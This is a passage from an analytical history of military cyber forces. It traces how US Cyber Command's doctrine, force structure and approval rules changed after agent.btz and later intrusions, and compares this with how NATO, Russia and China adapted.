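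Lynn's article supports a weaker link between the infection and Cyber Command than its opening suggests. Lynn attributes the June 2009 order creating the command to the scale of the work, which had outgrown a "loose confederation" of task forces. Gates didn't mention the infection in the order either, citing instead the military's growing dependence on networks and the growing number of threats. But the incident was still classified, so he might have left it out even if it influenced him.

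The infection probably explains when the command was created and why it was tied so closely to the NSA. NSA analysts had found the program, and NSA hackers had tracked its variants abroad. Alexander used the episode to argue that the new command should draw on the agency's foreign intelligence to defend military networks, and Lynn lists that link among the most important reasons for creating the command. Without agent.btz, the Pentagon would likely have merged the two task forces at some point, perhaps years later and with a weaker connection to the NSA. This is a guess, but unlike the claim that the infection alone caused the command, it fits all the dates.

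### Strategy in 2011, doctrine in 2013

The command opened without doctrine of its own, as Young complained at the time. The Pentagon's *Strategy for Operating in Cyberspace*, published in July 2011, developed themes from Lynn's article, such as treating cyberspace as a domain of warfare and working with allies and industry. It set aims but gave planners no instructions for running an operation.

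The Joint Chiefs issued Joint Publication 3-12, *Cyberspace Operations*, internally in February 2013. According to UNICOM Government's *DoD releases joint military doctrine cyberspace operations*, it brought together guidance previously scattered across more than a dozen publications. The Pentagon did not release an unclassified version until October 2014, so for 20 months outsiders could not read the rules that American cyber forces were meant to follow.

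The publication sorts cyberspace operations by their purpose. Jeffrey Caton's 2019 monograph for the U.S. Army War College sets out the categories, and the events of 2008 help to show how they differ:

- Network operations build, configure, patch and secure the department's own systems. The ban on USB drives would fall here.
- Defensive operations protect those systems against threats. Hunting for agent.btz on military computers would be an "internal defensive measure". Neutralizing it on a foreign computer, as the offensive task force proposed, would be a "response action", which needs separate authorization because it takes place outside the defended network.
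- Offensive operations project power by applying force in or through cyberspace.

The line between network operations and defensive operations reflects an old difference in status. *What Is a Cyber Warrior?* (2021), a history of American military cyber expertise, explains that officers were slow to see patching and password management, done mostly by communications units, as a kind of warfighting. They more readily accepted activities aimed at a particular enemy. Agent.btz had spread through lapses in the lower-status work, including careless use of removable drives and a Windows feature that administrators could have switched off.

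The Joint Chiefs issued new editions in June 2018 and December 2022, so the doctrine has gone roughly five years between revisions.

### A force to do the work

Doctrine was of limited use without skilled people to carry it out. In early 2012 Alexander told Congress that the command and the country were critically short of skilled workers. About 11,000 people worked on cyber operations across the command and its service components, but each service trained and organized them differently, so it was hard to judge how much they could do together.

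In late 2012 Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter approved the Cyber Mission Force, with 133 teams and 6,187 posts. The services would supply the teams, and Cyber Command would set common standards for 42 kinds of job. There were three main types of team. National mission teams would defend the country against a major cyberattack, combat mission teams would support regional and other commanders, and cyber protection teams would defend military networks. Support teams backed up the first two types. Slightly more than half of the teams, 68 of the 133, were protection teams.

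One influential congressman called the staffing cost "enormous". All the teams reached initial capability on October 21, 2016, and the whole force reached full capability in mid-2018. U.S. Cyber Command's official history says the force reached its full projected strength in 2018, but puts it at about 5,000 people "at the time of the announcement". Caton gives the same figure for initial capability in 2016, so the history probably repeated an old number. If it didn't, the Pentagon declared the force complete with about a fifth of its posts empty.

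Cyber Command's headquarters inherited just over 500 posts from the two task forces, though planners expected it to need more than 900 by fiscal year 2012. Admiral Michael Rogers, who succeeded Alexander in 2014, told Congress a year later that its builders had begun by "cutting manning to the bone", giving up vital support functions and institutional infrastructure to build mission capabilities as fast as possible. His concern was staffing; he had no complaint about the command's authorities or the scope of its organizations.

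In 2015, Rogers also added a headquarters to oversee the daily operation and defense of the department's networks as a whole. Chilton had needed something like it in 2008, when he tried to count the department's computers.

The table counts the months from October 24, 2008.

| Response | Date | Months after the shock |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on removable drives | November 2008 | About 1 |
| Gates's order for Cyber Command | June 23, 2009 | 8 |
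| Cyber Command begins operations | May 21, 2010 | 19 |
| Cyberspace strategy | July 2011 | 33 |
| Approval of the Cyber Mission Force | Late 2012 | About 50 |
| Joint Publication 3-12, internal | February 2013 | About 52 |
| Joint Publication 3-12, public | October 2014 | About 72 |
| First capability of all 133 teams | October 21, 2016 | 96 |
| Full capability of the force | Mid-2018 | About 115 |

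Agent.btz had less influence on the events in the later rows than on those in the earlier ones. By 2012 the Pentagon had other reasons to want cyber teams, including intrusions into the control systems of American power and water plants. The 115-month lag measures how long the military took to build a working force after the infection, but not all of that time was a response to it.

### CYBERCOM 2.0 and the argument over a separate service

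Cyber Command became a full combatant command in May 2018 and changed its approach to adversaries at the same time. The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps continued to recruit, train and promote its specialists, and reformers have argued about that arrangement ever since.

The Pentagon's answer is CYBERCOM 2.0, which began as a review under way by January 2024. In November 2025 the department announced a revised model for how the services would generate cyber forces. On August 7, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth presented CYBERCOM 2.0 as the command's largest transformation since it opened more than 16 years earlier. *Hegseth's Cybercom 2.0* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI, quotes his promise of "ripping out bureaucratic debris" and describes a plan to replace the old talent management system with a merit-based one.

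The plan ran into trouble over pay. The Pentagon had designed Cyber Mastery Incentive Pay to replace the services' own bonuses, but days before the launch, troops and service leaders expected pay cuts, which experts had warned could hurt morale. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon averts cyber pay cuts — for now — with one-year C-MIP ‘transition plan’* (2026), the department then let the services keep their old programs for a year, which also gives people time to raise their skills.

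Some members of Congress want to go further and create a separate cyber service. In June 2026 Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed an amendment to create one under the Army, much as the Marine Corps sits under the Navy Department. The amendment failed narrowly in committee, but the senators advanced separate provisions to examine Cyber Command's role and resources (Novelly, 2026, *Push for new Cyber Force service branch narrowly fails in the Senate*).

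Supporters of a new cyber service say the problem is structural. In *The US military is not organized for cyber war*, Lonergan and Montgomery (2026) complained that too much of the debate treats the proposal as a judgment of Cyber Command's performance, and argued that even a well-run command could need a new service. The distinction is fair, because Cyber Command decides how to use its teams but depends on four other organizations to produce them.

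The main practical objection to an independent cyber service is disruption. Two Washington think tanks, the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, worked through a plan for one and estimated that it would require $10 billion and at least a year (Stassis, 2026, *Creating a separate Cyber Force would require $10 billion*). The Cyber Mission Force took more than five years to go from approval to full capability, even though existing services were building it.

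A middle course is for Cyber Command to fix recruitment and training with the powers it already has. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) notes that Congress has given it powers over budgets, purchasing and personnel that resemble those of a military department. If CYBERCOM 2.0 succeeds in using them this way, the case for a new service weakens. Its success is harder to judge because the delayed pay program, one of the main incentives in the new system, won't fully apply until late 2027.

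## From restraint to persistent engagement, 2012 to 2018

When Cyber Command opened, it had permission to do little outside the military's own networks. In October 2012, President Barack Obama set the rules for going further in Presidential Policy Directive 20, or PPD-20. According to *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity*, by the privacy group EPIC, the directive stayed secret until June 7, 2013, when the *Guardian* published a copy that Edward Snowden had leaked from the NSA.

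PPD-20 was policy, not doctrine, but it probably slowed the development of doctrine because it gave Cyber Command few chances to gain the experience abroad that doctrine writers draw on.

### The rules of restraint

The text of PPD-20, the White House's *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, left the existing rules for spying and for defending a network with its owner's consent mostly alone. Its main subject was "cyber effects" outside the government's own networks, meaning the disruption, manipulation or destruction of computers or their data. An operation of this kind was defensive if it answered an attack or an imminent threat, and offensive otherwise. A planner who wanted to cause such effects faced several conditions:

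- The president had to approve any operation reasonably likely to have "significant consequences". Deaths counted, but so did serious damage to foreign policy or a significant response against the United States.
- The government needed the consent of countries where it expected effects, and of countries hosting the American computers involved. There were exceptions for self-defense and for military action the president had already approved, and the president could grant others.
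- Against persistent malicious activity, agencies could act only if network defense and law enforcement weren't enough, and then only with "the minimum action required".
- Planners had to coordinate with the State Department, the intelligence agencies and others. Policy disputes that they couldn't settle went to a committee of deputy department heads and then to the cabinet-level Principals Committee.

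Under PPD-20, the secretary of defense could act in an emergency without the president's prior approval, but only to prevent imminent deaths or lasting national damage. Despite these limits, the directive required the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to plan which foreign systems the United States should be able to attack.

The public summary of PPD-20, which Warner quotes, committed the government to "the least action necessary to mitigate threats". This restraint made sense if the threat of heavy retaliation would deter the worst attacks, as it is supposed to do with nuclear weapons. Warner writes that the Joint Chiefs had applied this deterrence model to cyberspace almost by default in 2004. In 2012 General Alexander assured Congress that anyone contemplating a crippling cyberattack would be taking "a grave risk". The month Obama signed PPD-20, Defense Secretary Leon Panetta warned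 of a "cyber Pearl Harbor". His successor, Chuck Hagel, promised "an approach of restraint" outside government networks in 2014, according to a retrospective by the defense news site C4ISRNET.

The nuclear comparison fit low-level intrusions poorly. A nuclear explosion is unambiguous, while a cyber weapon can have barely noticeable effects, as Lin (2022) points out in *President Biden's Policy Changes for Offensive Cyber Operations*. An intruder who only copies files can stay below any threshold for retaliation and come back the next day. Alexander admitted to Congress in 2013 that "we are not deterring the seemingly low-level harassment". A year later he said that people had once thought of cyber operations as something like nuclear exchanges or commando raids, but that the military had instead met long campaigns that demanded "continuous, persistent engagement". Four years later, Cyber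 Command adopted "persistent engagement" as the name of its approach.

### Four intrusions and their limited effects

In 2013 intruders breached the Navy Marine Corps Intranet, a huge unclassified internal network. Vice Admiral Michael Rogers, who then ran the Navy's cyber forces, used the breach to start a longer and broader repair effort than expelling the intruders required. Warner reads Rogers's testimony as a sign that the division between "operational" and "business" systems had become obsolete. But Rogers's successor, Vice Admiral Jan Tighe, said in 2014 that understanding got "a lot more spotty" lower down the ranks. As far as the public record shows, the response was limited to the Navy's own network and didn't change the rules for acting abroad.

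In November 2014 hackers wiped computers at Sony Pictures and published its internal emails, apparently over a comedy about killing North Korea's leader. The FBI blamed North Korea. Obama promised a proportional response and imposed new sanctions in January 2015. The public response was financial and diplomatic, and PPD-20 stayed in force.

The Office of Personnel Management, the U.S. government's human resources agency, disclosed in June 2015 that intruders had stolen its records. The stolen records included background-check files on about 21.5 million people, many of whom had security clearances. American officials suspected China. The agency's director resigned, and civilian agencies rushed to fix basic weaknesses. Military retaliation was hard to justify because the theft was espionage of a kind the United States also practices.

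Congress responded in 2015 with a statute directing the secretary of defense to prepare for cyber operations against foreign powers that attacked the United States or "a United States person", a phrase broad enough to cover Sony. Lawfare's *New Authorities for Military Cyber Operations and Surveillance, Including TMA* explains that the secretary could conduct these operations only when "appropriately authorized", so the authorization still had to come from elsewhere. In July 2016 Obama issued another directive, which the White House's *Presidential Policy Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) called a "major milestone". It covered how federal agencies should coordinate after a major incident, not what the military could do to stop the next one.

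Even the critics of restraint still thought in terms of deterrence. Senator John McCain, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, complained in September 2015 that "we are not winning the fight in cyberspace". He wanted a more credible threat of retaliation. Rogers, by then head of Cyber Command, mostly agreed, though in 2016 he began to talk about giving leaders options to stop a conflict before it began.

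Russia's interference in the 2016 presidential election was harder to dismiss as someone else's problem. Russian intelligence stole emails from the Democratic Party and gave them to the press, while other Russian operators tried to divide American voters online. None of this touched a military network or came close to an act of war, but it reached the center of American politics. Obama expelled Russian diplomats and imposed sanctions that December. The interference later gave Congress a reason to include elections in a law on military cyber operations, but PPD-20 stayed in force for 21 months after the election.

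### What Operation Glowing Symphony taught

Meanwhile, Cyber Command was learning from its own operations how slowly the rules worked. In mid-2016 Rogers created a task force called ARES to fight the Islamic State (ISIS) online. Earlier attacks had achieved little because ISIS replaced its servers almost as soon as they went down. ARES found that the group's administrators, out of laziness, were managing its whole media network through about ten accounts and servers. Seizing them all in one night might do lasting harm.

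Some of those nodes were outside Iraq and Syria, the countries where American forces had authority to fight, so the plan needed approval from much of the government. The *USCYBERCOM 30-Day Assessment of Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY*, Cyber Command's heavily redacted review, describes the process. Planners circulated the concept to partner agencies and briefed the State Department. A targeting board confirmed that ISIS was a valid military target. Each mission needed an intelligence assessment, a political-military assessment, a legal review and a written concept of operations. A 2007 agreement with the Justice Department and the intelligence agencies also required planners to check targets for conflicts with other agencies' operations.

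When the round ended, some agencies objected. Rogers tried to win them over but couldn't settle every concern, so he took the dispute to the secretary of defense. The Deputies and Principals Committees met, and the planners changed the concept. All of this happened even though the planners had estimated that the operation would cause no collateral effects.

The attack finally went ahead in November 2016. One operator told National Public Radio that it was like "shooting fish in a barrel". The 30-day assessment, released that December, criticized the approval process. It found that time spent negotiating over objections had prevented the command from carrying out part of its original plan (the redactions hide which part), and that the government's policies did not meet "the demand for speed, scale, and scope" of such operations. The later *USCYBERCOM 120-Day Assessment of Operation GLOWING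 SYMPHONY* found that coordination during the operation was working well, but that without policy changes the command's ability to challenge ISIS would remain limited.

The 30-day assessment recommended testing the new procedures in further operations before considering whether to delegate more authority. The objecting agencies also had reason for concern, since disabling a server can cut off the intelligence being collected from it.

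It is hard to say how much the operation achieved. Ashton Carter, the defense secretary who had ordered the campaign, later said he was "largely disappointed" in Cyber Command's effectiveness against ISIS. He also faulted the intelligence agencies for delaying Cyber Command's tools or trying to block them. But Carter left office in January 2017, before much of the supporting cyber work took place. The National Security Archive's *Joint Task Force ARES and Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* (2018) cites, as partial evidence of success, academic research that found a sizable drop in ISIS's online activity. But the group was losing its territory in the same period, which would have hurt its propaganda anyway.

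The operation's lessons changed procedures sooner than doctrine. C4ISRNET's *What new documents say about US partner cyber operations* (2020) reports that a deconfliction process the reviewers had asked for was in place by January 2020. A Cyber Command briefing from around the time of the operation had also urged adding the lessons to the joint publication on targeting. Martelle (2019), who found the briefing, had seen no public update to that publication nearly three years later.

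### Six months in 2018

On March 23, 2018, Cyber Command published a 12-page "Command Vision". Its approach, which the command came to call persistent engagement, was to contest adversaries continuously, as close as possible to where their activity starts. In *United States Cyber Command's New Vision*, Harknett (2018) argues that adversaries deliberately keep each operation too small to provoke a military response, but the operations add up to campaigns that weaken American power. Threatening to punish a big attack does nothing to stop these campaigns, he argues, while constant interference forces an adversary to spend time and people on protecting its own systems. Harknett had been a scholar-in-residence at the command and had advised on the approach, so he writes as an advocate.

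Cyber Command became a full combatant command on May 4, 2018, under General Paul Nakasone, who had led ARES during Glowing Symphony. In June, before that year's changes in law and presidential policy, the Joint Chiefs reissued Joint Publication 3-12. Warner notes that the new edition no longer classified offensive and defensive cyber missions as "information operations", the category the Pentagon had put them in in 1996.

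Congress acted in August through the annual defense authorization act. Chesney (2018), in *The Law of Military Cyber Operations and the New NDAA*, explains the two provisions that mattered most. Section 1632 settled a legal dispute by classifying hidden cyber operations outside war zones as "traditional military activity" rather than "covert action", which requires a formal presidential finding. Section 1642 authorized Cyber Command, on orders from the president and secretary of defense, to take proportional action against "active, systematic, and ongoing" campaigns of cyberattack by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran, expressly including attempts to influence American elections. Chesney doubts that the president needed this permission, but it removed an excuse for inaction.

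That same month President Donald Trump replaced PPD-20 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which let him delegate authority over cyber operations to the secretary of defense. The memorandum is still classified. Members of Congress waited more than 17 months to read it, according to the technology news site MeriTalk.

In September the Department of Defense (2018) published the summary of a new cyber strategy. It committed the department to "defend forward to disrupt or halt malicious cyber activity at its source", including activity below the level of armed conflict. Persistent engagement became the operational approach within that strategy. The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon's Cyber Strategy* called "defend forward" a clearer version of an idea from the 2015 strategy, which had already assigned the military to defend the nation in cyberspace. If so, the bigger change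 was in who could approve cyber operations.

### What a commander could now do

Suppose Cyber Command finds a rented server in a third country that a Russian group is using to run fake American accounts before an election. It wants to knock the server offline without revealing who did it.

1. Lawyers classify the operation. Before 2018 another agency could argue that it was covert action. Congress's negotiators reported that such objections had limited the Pentagon to operations it could conduct openly, from computers traceable to it. After section 1632 that argument no longer worked.
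2. The commander needs authority. Under PPD-20 a contested proposal could go all the way to the White House. Under NSPM-13 the president can delegate authority for a whole mission, such as protecting an election, to the secretary of defense, who can pass it to the commander.
3. Other agencies comment. The old process ran through the National Security Council, and "anyone could stop the process at any point", a Joint Staff general, Alexus Grynkewich, explained in Breaking Defense's *Trump Eases Cyber Ops, But Safeguards Remain* (2018). Agencies still comment under NSPM-13, but the Pentagon runs the process. An objection from the State Department is no longer a veto.
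4. Someone decides what to tell the country that hosts the server. PPD-20 normally required its consent. Public accounts don't give the rule in NSPM-13, but later arguments in Washington were about whether to notify such countries, which suggests that consent was no longer the norm.
5. The command acts. If the group moves to another server the next day, the command can presumably follow it under the same authority, without a fresh round of approvals.
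6. The secretary of defense notifies the armed services committees of Congress within 48 hours, as a 2017 law requires for operations outside combat zones.

Grynkewich stressed that some decisions would always stay with the president, and that it would be "a while" before authority reached anyone as junior as a sergeant. But the default had changed since 2016, when an operation waited until objections were settled. By 2020 another general, Dennis Crall, described a process that "defaults toward action", as C4ISRNET's *What new documents reveal about Cyber Command's biggest operation* (2020) paraphrased him.

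President Joe Biden later restored some of the balance. According to Lin's summary of a May 2022 *Washington Post* report, the Pentagon had been able to override the State Department without explanation and without the White House knowing. Biden's revision required it to keep both informed of its reasons, but the Pentagon appears to have kept the authority to proceed.

### A change without a shock

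Nothing in 2018 resembled agent.btz. Of the four intrusions, only the Navy breach of 2013 hit a military network, and nobody credits it with ending restraint. The other three struck a company, a civilian agency and a political party. Frustration over them built up and changed American policy, and Congress then put the change into law.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Congress Urges Cyber Ops Against Russia, Others* quotes the negotiators' report on the defense act, in which they accused the executive branch of having "squandered years in interagency deliberations" and criticized its "passivity" toward Russia. The negotiators needed more than one attempt to pass a provision on offensive cyber policy. Inside Defense reported that they removed one from the defense bill in 2017, and that the White House said in 2018 that it "strongly objects" to the same language.

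The White House supported the provision on traditional military activity, and NSPM-13 came so soon after the act that officials must have been drafting it while Congress was still writing the act. The new administration's dislike of its predecessor's rules may have mattered as much as the law. John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, boasted that "our hands are not tied as they were in the Obama administration".

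The adaptation lag is therefore hard to measure. NSPM-13 replaced PPD-20 after about 70 months, which was 21 months after the 2016 election and 20 months after Cyber Command's first review of Glowing Symphony. Each figure counts from a different grievance, and there is no good reason to prefer one. It's safer to say that an approval process everyone in the command found too slow took most of six years to change, with no emergency to speed it up.

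### Does constant engagement risk escalation?

Critics worried that an adversary who kept finding Americans in its networks would hit back harder. Jack Goldsmith and Alex Loomis argue that the United States might lose most from that contest because it depends so heavily on computers, according to a summary by Chatham House, the London research institute. Chatham House also reports that the head of France's cyber command was uneasy about "relatively aggressive" American operations on European networks. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, bureaucratic pressure is another risk, because dozens of countries have set up cyber commands and each has to justify its existence, in part by attacking rivals.

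In *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition, Cyberspace Interaction Dynamics, and Escalation*, Fischerkeller and Harknett (2018) replied that the fear of escalation came from studying the wrong cases, cyberattacks that might destroy things or kill people. Most activity happens far below that level, in a space they called "agreed competition". Rivals there tacitly accept that they will stay short of armed conflict but compete hard below that limit, so more activity there isn't a step toward war.

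Emily Goldman later joined them in writing a book on the theory. A letter defending the theory, published by NDU Press (2023), distinguishes nuclear, conventional and cyber environments and holds that security works differently in each. In the letter's account, nuclear security comes from nobody acting, while in cyberspace a state that waits loses ground. Deterrence still has a role in preventing armed conflict.

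The theory explains well why years of small intrusions never produced a war. The word "agreed" is its weak point, because the rivals never negotiated a limit and two governments could place it differently. If Moscow considers its power grid off limits and Washington considers preparatory intrusions there acceptable, Washington may cross Moscow's limit without knowing it.

Borghard and Lonergan, in *What Do the Trump Administration's Changes to PPD-20 Mean*, doubted the danger for more practical reasons. A victim needs time to work out who attacked it, and even then may have no tool ready for a suitable target, because gaining access to an important system takes long preparation. They still wanted standing rules of engagement for Cyber Command, and warned that a weaker adversary might retaliate by other means.

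Healey and Jervis, in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), found strong evidence that cyber operations had generally not led to larger conflicts, though they thought that could change in a crisis. But much of the evidence available in 2020 came from the years of restraint, so it is a weaker guide to what happens when the United States is constantly active.

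The 2018 midterm elections were the first test of the new approach. Nakasone drew on his experience with ARES to form a "Russia Small Group" from Cyber Command and the NSA. He later told Congress that the command had carried out offensive cyber and information operations that disrupted people planning to undermine the vote. The elections passed without significant foreign interference. James Miller and Neal Pollard, writing in Lawfare, judged that the risk had fallen "with no apparent blowback", but acknowledged that Russia might come back stronger.

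That is encouraging, but the evidence comes from only one election. Nobody outside Russia knows what its operators had planned for a midterm, which may have interested them less than a presidential race. Most of the people vouching for the operation had run it or heard about it in secret briefings. When a senator asked Nakasone whether it was "not a coincidence" that the vote went smoothly, he replied only that election security had been the top priority.

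The Russia Small Group also began "hunt forward" missions, in which American teams search a foreign government's networks for intruders at its invitation. Cyber Command publishes some of the malware it finds so that security companies can block it. Nakasone credited these missions with the "mass inoculation of millions of systems". They are probably the least provocative part of persistent engagement. They may not have needed the 2018 changes, because PPD-20 already classed protecting a network with its owner's consent as ordinary defense.

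Healey and Snyder looked back on eight years of the approach in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium* (September 2026). They accept that it may impose costs on adversaries, but think it unlikely to bring the long-term stability its theorists expected.

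## NATO, Russia, China, Britain and Japan, 2007 to 2026

The American lags might only reflect the habits of one very large bureaucracy. Other armed forces have also had attacks, embarrassments and reorganizations since 2007, and their records, though thinner, allow a rough comparison.

### Estonia and NATO's quick response

In late April 2007 the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial out of central Tallinn. For three weeks afterwards, attackers used computers around the world to flood Estonian websites with requests and block real visitors, which is called a distributed denial-of-service attack. Parliament, ministries, banks and newspapers had trouble staying online.

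*2007 cyber attacks on Estonia*, a case study by NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research center, concludes that the attackers could have done much more damage if they had wanted to, and that they probably meant to show what they could do and sow confusion. Many Estonians blamed the Russian government, which denied involvement. An Estonian court convicted only one person, a 20-year-old student fined for attacking a political party's website.

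NATO had largely dismissed an earlier warning, when its own networks came under attack during the Kosovo war in 1999. At the time, "cyber was regarded as a purely technical issue," the former NATO official Sorin Ducaru recalled in The CyberWire's *How an alliance evolves in cyberspace*. The allies put cyber defense on their political agenda in 2002 and called for better protection of their information systems in 2006, according to the Estonian Atlantic Treaty Association's history *Cyber defence*.

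NATO moved faster after the attacks on Estonia. Defense ministers agreed in June 2007 that the matter was urgent, and in October they asked for a policy. The alliance approved its first cyber defense policy in January 2008, about nine months after the attacks began. Ducaru credited the 2008 measures with dividing up responsibilities, setting up a management structure and introducing mandatory defensive benchmarks. The benchmarks are the closest NATO came to a first order. NATO was slower than the Pentagon, which banned USB drives about a month after discovering agent.btz, but NATO had 26 governments to consult.

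On May 14, 2008, Estonia and six other NATO members founded the Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Tallinn. General James Mattis, then one of NATO's two supreme commanders, called the need for it "compelling", according to NATO's account of the signing. Estonia had proposed the center in 2004, the year it joined the alliance, and NATO approved the concept in 2006, according to CCDCOE's *Our mission & vision*. The 2007 attacks persuaded other countries to support the existing plan, much as agent.btz sped up the merger of the American task forces.

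The center also commands no forces. It does research, trains people and runs exercises. Its best-known product, the *Tallinn Manual* of 2013, sets out how a group of legal experts thought international law applied to cyber warfare. No government has to follow it. NATO needed about 13 months to create a new organization if a research and training center counts, and more than ten years if the organization has to help run military operations.

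### Why the rest took a decade

NATO decides by consensus, so one reluctant government can hold up the other members. The 2008 measures required little of member governments because the benchmarks protected networks the alliance already shared, and the Tallinn center needed only enough volunteer sponsors.

Collective defense was much harder to agree on. Article 5 of NATO's founding treaty treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all, and in May 2007 Estonia's defense minister pointed out that the alliance did not regard a cyberattack as clear military action. To change that, every member government would have had to accept that a flood of web traffic, possibly from an unidentifiable source, might oblige it to help. At their Wales summit in September 2014, some 88 months after the attacks on Estonia, the allies declared that a cyberattack could lead them to invoke Article 5, but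 left the decision to the alliance's governing council, case by case.

The vagueness probably made agreement possible. It also had a military use, since an attacker who doesn't know the threshold can't safely stay just below it. In 2021 the allies accepted that a series of smaller attacks might together amount to an armed attack.

NATO recognized cyberspace as a domain of operations at its Warsaw summit in July 2016, 12 years after the American Joint Chiefs did. In November 2017 the allies' defense ministers agreed to set up a Cyberspace Operations Centre at NATO's military headquarters in Belgium, and NATO leaders confirmed the decision at a summit in July 2018. NATO's first doctrine for cyberspace operations followed in January 2020, about 12 years and nine months after the attacks on Estonia. In July 2024 the allies agreed to create an Integrated Cyber Defence Centre, meant to bring together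 civilian and military defenders and industry.

The operations center coordinates but does not own weapons. NATO's *Cyber defence* describes an agreement that the alliance can draw on its members' national cyber capabilities for operations and missions. Suppose a NATO commander wants to shut down a server that an enemy's supply trucks depend on:

1. The commander's staff describes the effect they want, such as keeping the server offline for six hours on a certain night.
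2. Members with suitable capabilities can volunteer. None has to.
3. The volunteer's own operators carry out the attack under their own national laws and chain of command.
4. The commander learns whether the server went down, but not necessarily how.

Governments insist on an arrangement like this because a hacking tool depends on a flaw that the victim hasn't noticed, and every ally that learns of the flaw could leak it. The alliance therefore borrows its ability to attack from its members, and how much it has at any time depends on which of them volunteer.

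Consensus can't be the whole explanation, because Estonia was slow too, and it could act without other countries' agreement. Hybrid CoE's *Cyber deterrence* (2021), a study of Estonian policy, lists three national cybersecurity strategies, the first beginning in 2008. Estonia combined resilience at home with international partnerships and the public naming of attackers. Volunteers formed a cyber unit in the country's reserve Defence League, but the regular armed forces did not open their Cyber Command until August 2018, more than 11 years after the attacks. The attacks had struck banks and newspapers, so civilian agencies were the natural responders.

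The later NATO decisions also had other causes. Cyberattacks accompanied Russia's invasion of Georgia in 2008, and the Wales summit came six months after Russia annexed Crimea. As with the later responses to agent.btz, the number of months since the attacks on Estonia shows how much time passed more than how long the attacks took to bring about each decision.

### Russia: a lost argument

Russia defeated Georgia in five days in August 2008, but parts of its armed forces believed they had lost the "information war". Giles (2011), in *Information Troops*, describes postwar appraisals that criticized the information campaign and led commentators to call for dedicated information troops, whose duties would have included cyber operations. No such unit had appeared when he wrote. Gavin Wilde, in a 2022 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, adds that Russian theorists were dismayed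 by how well Georgia had kept communicating with its own public and won sympathy abroad.

Georgia only loosely fits the idea of a cyber shock, because Russian officers complained mainly about persuasion, not about intruders in their command systems. Russia's official review did find technical as well as psychological deficiencies, according to *From Georgia to Crimea*, an article in the European security journal *Concordiam*.

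The Russian defense ministry's main published response was *Conceptual Views Regarding the Activities of the Armed Forces*, which came out in January 2011, 29 months after the war. In English translation, *Conceptual Views* defines information war to include damaging another state's computer systems, undermining its political and economic order and "massive brainwashing of the population". Under this definition, a stolen password and a television broadcast can be parts of the same operation. American doctrine moved the other way in 2018, when it stopped classifying offensive and defensive cyber missions as information operations.

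Most of the rules in the Russian paper are peaceful. The armed forces should try negotiation and the UN Security Council first, but they keep the right of self-defense if a conflict escalates. Using the armed forces abroad in the "information space" requires a resolution based on a decision by the Federation Council, the upper house of parliament, just as sending troops does. One rule lets Russia station information security forces in other countries that agree to it, which on paper is similar to an American "hunt forward" mission.

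The rules most likely to come from the Georgian experience are that commanders should promptly explain the causes of a conflict to the world and keep the media informed while it lasts. The paper doesn't acknowledge any failure, though. Its introduction cites recent conflicts and training as evidence that the armed forces already have "an integral system" for handling conflict in the information space.

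The paper was a poor guide to what Russian hackers would do. Wilde notes that Russian doctrinal writing mostly discusses offensive cyber capabilities when accusing the United States and its allies of having them. Five years after the paper came out, Russian military intelligence stole the Democratic Party's emails, and there is no public evidence that the Federation Council voted on the operation.

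Organizational change in Russia took longer. A deputy prime minister mentioned talks about a cyber command in March 2012, and in 2013 Defense Minister Sergei Shoigu announced a "hunt" for young programmers. Wilde finds that the Federal Security Service (FSB), military intelligence and the interior ministry were still resisting a larger military role in 2014. Russia reportedly created its information operations troops in October or November 2015, about 86 months after the Georgian war. Shoigu confirmed their existence to parliament in February 2017, and one commercial estimate put them at roughly 1,000 people.

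According to the *per Concordiam* article, dedicated information troops applied the lessons of Georgia in Ukraine in 2014, but in Wilde's timeline the force was still being planned that spring. Existing units probably did the work, particularly the psychological warfare units that military intelligence already ran.

Russia gained other reasons to want such a force in the intervening years. The Arab Spring and the large protests in Moscow in 2011 and 2012 convinced Russian leaders that foreigners were using social media to organize unrest. That fear would explain why the information operations troops focused on counterpropaganda.

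Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, thirteen and a half years after the war in Georgia, tested the result. Russian hackers disrupted the satellite company Viasat as the invasion began, but the wider cyber campaign had less effect than many Western observers expected. Wilde suggests this was partly because the troops were young and inexperienced, and the best hackers worked for intelligence agencies that were better at subversion than at supporting an army. Wilde adds that the FSB and military intelligence were rivals, and that planning for the invasion was so secret that few people could prepare for it. Wilde also allows that Ukraine's defenses had improved after years of Russian attacks.

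All of this rests on incomplete evidence, including unverified leaks, and Wilde presents it as hypotheses. Russia does seem to have had a concept within three years, an organization within about seven, and nothing that was clearly a working force even after thirteen.

### China: reorganization without a shock

China created the Strategic Support Force in December 2015, which combined space, cyber, electronic and psychological warfare units from across the People's Liberation Army. *Force Design for the Twenty-First Century Fight*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, cites American estimates that the force had 200,000 to 250,000 people. That figure isn't comparable with the 6,187 posts in the American Cyber Mission Force, because the Chinese force also ran satellites and, later, the military's communications networks.

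No known intrusion or exercise prompted the change. *A New Step in China's Military Reform* (Wuthnow, 2025) explains it as part of President Xi Jinping's overhaul of the whole military. Xi wanted the services to fight together under joint commanders, and he wanted to break up corrupt centers of power and make better use of civilian resources. The overhaul created five regional theater commands, and the support force was supposed to supply them with information.

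On April 19, 2024, Xi abolished the Strategic Support Force after eight years and four months. He placed its space and cyber components, now the Aerospace Force and the Cyberspace Force, directly under the Central Military Commission, the high command that he chairs. A new Information Support Force took over communications networks. Defense ministry spokesman Wu Qian presented the change as restructuring and called the new force "a key underpinning" of the military's information networks, according to the bilingual transcript in Sina's *信息支援部队是全新打造的战略性兵种* (2024). The ministry gave no reason for abolishing the Strategic Support Force.

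Foreign analysts have filled the gap with at least three theories:

- The force was temporary from the start. Jamestown Foundation's *Planned Obsolescence* argues that it was probably meant to house immature space and cyber units until they could stand alone.
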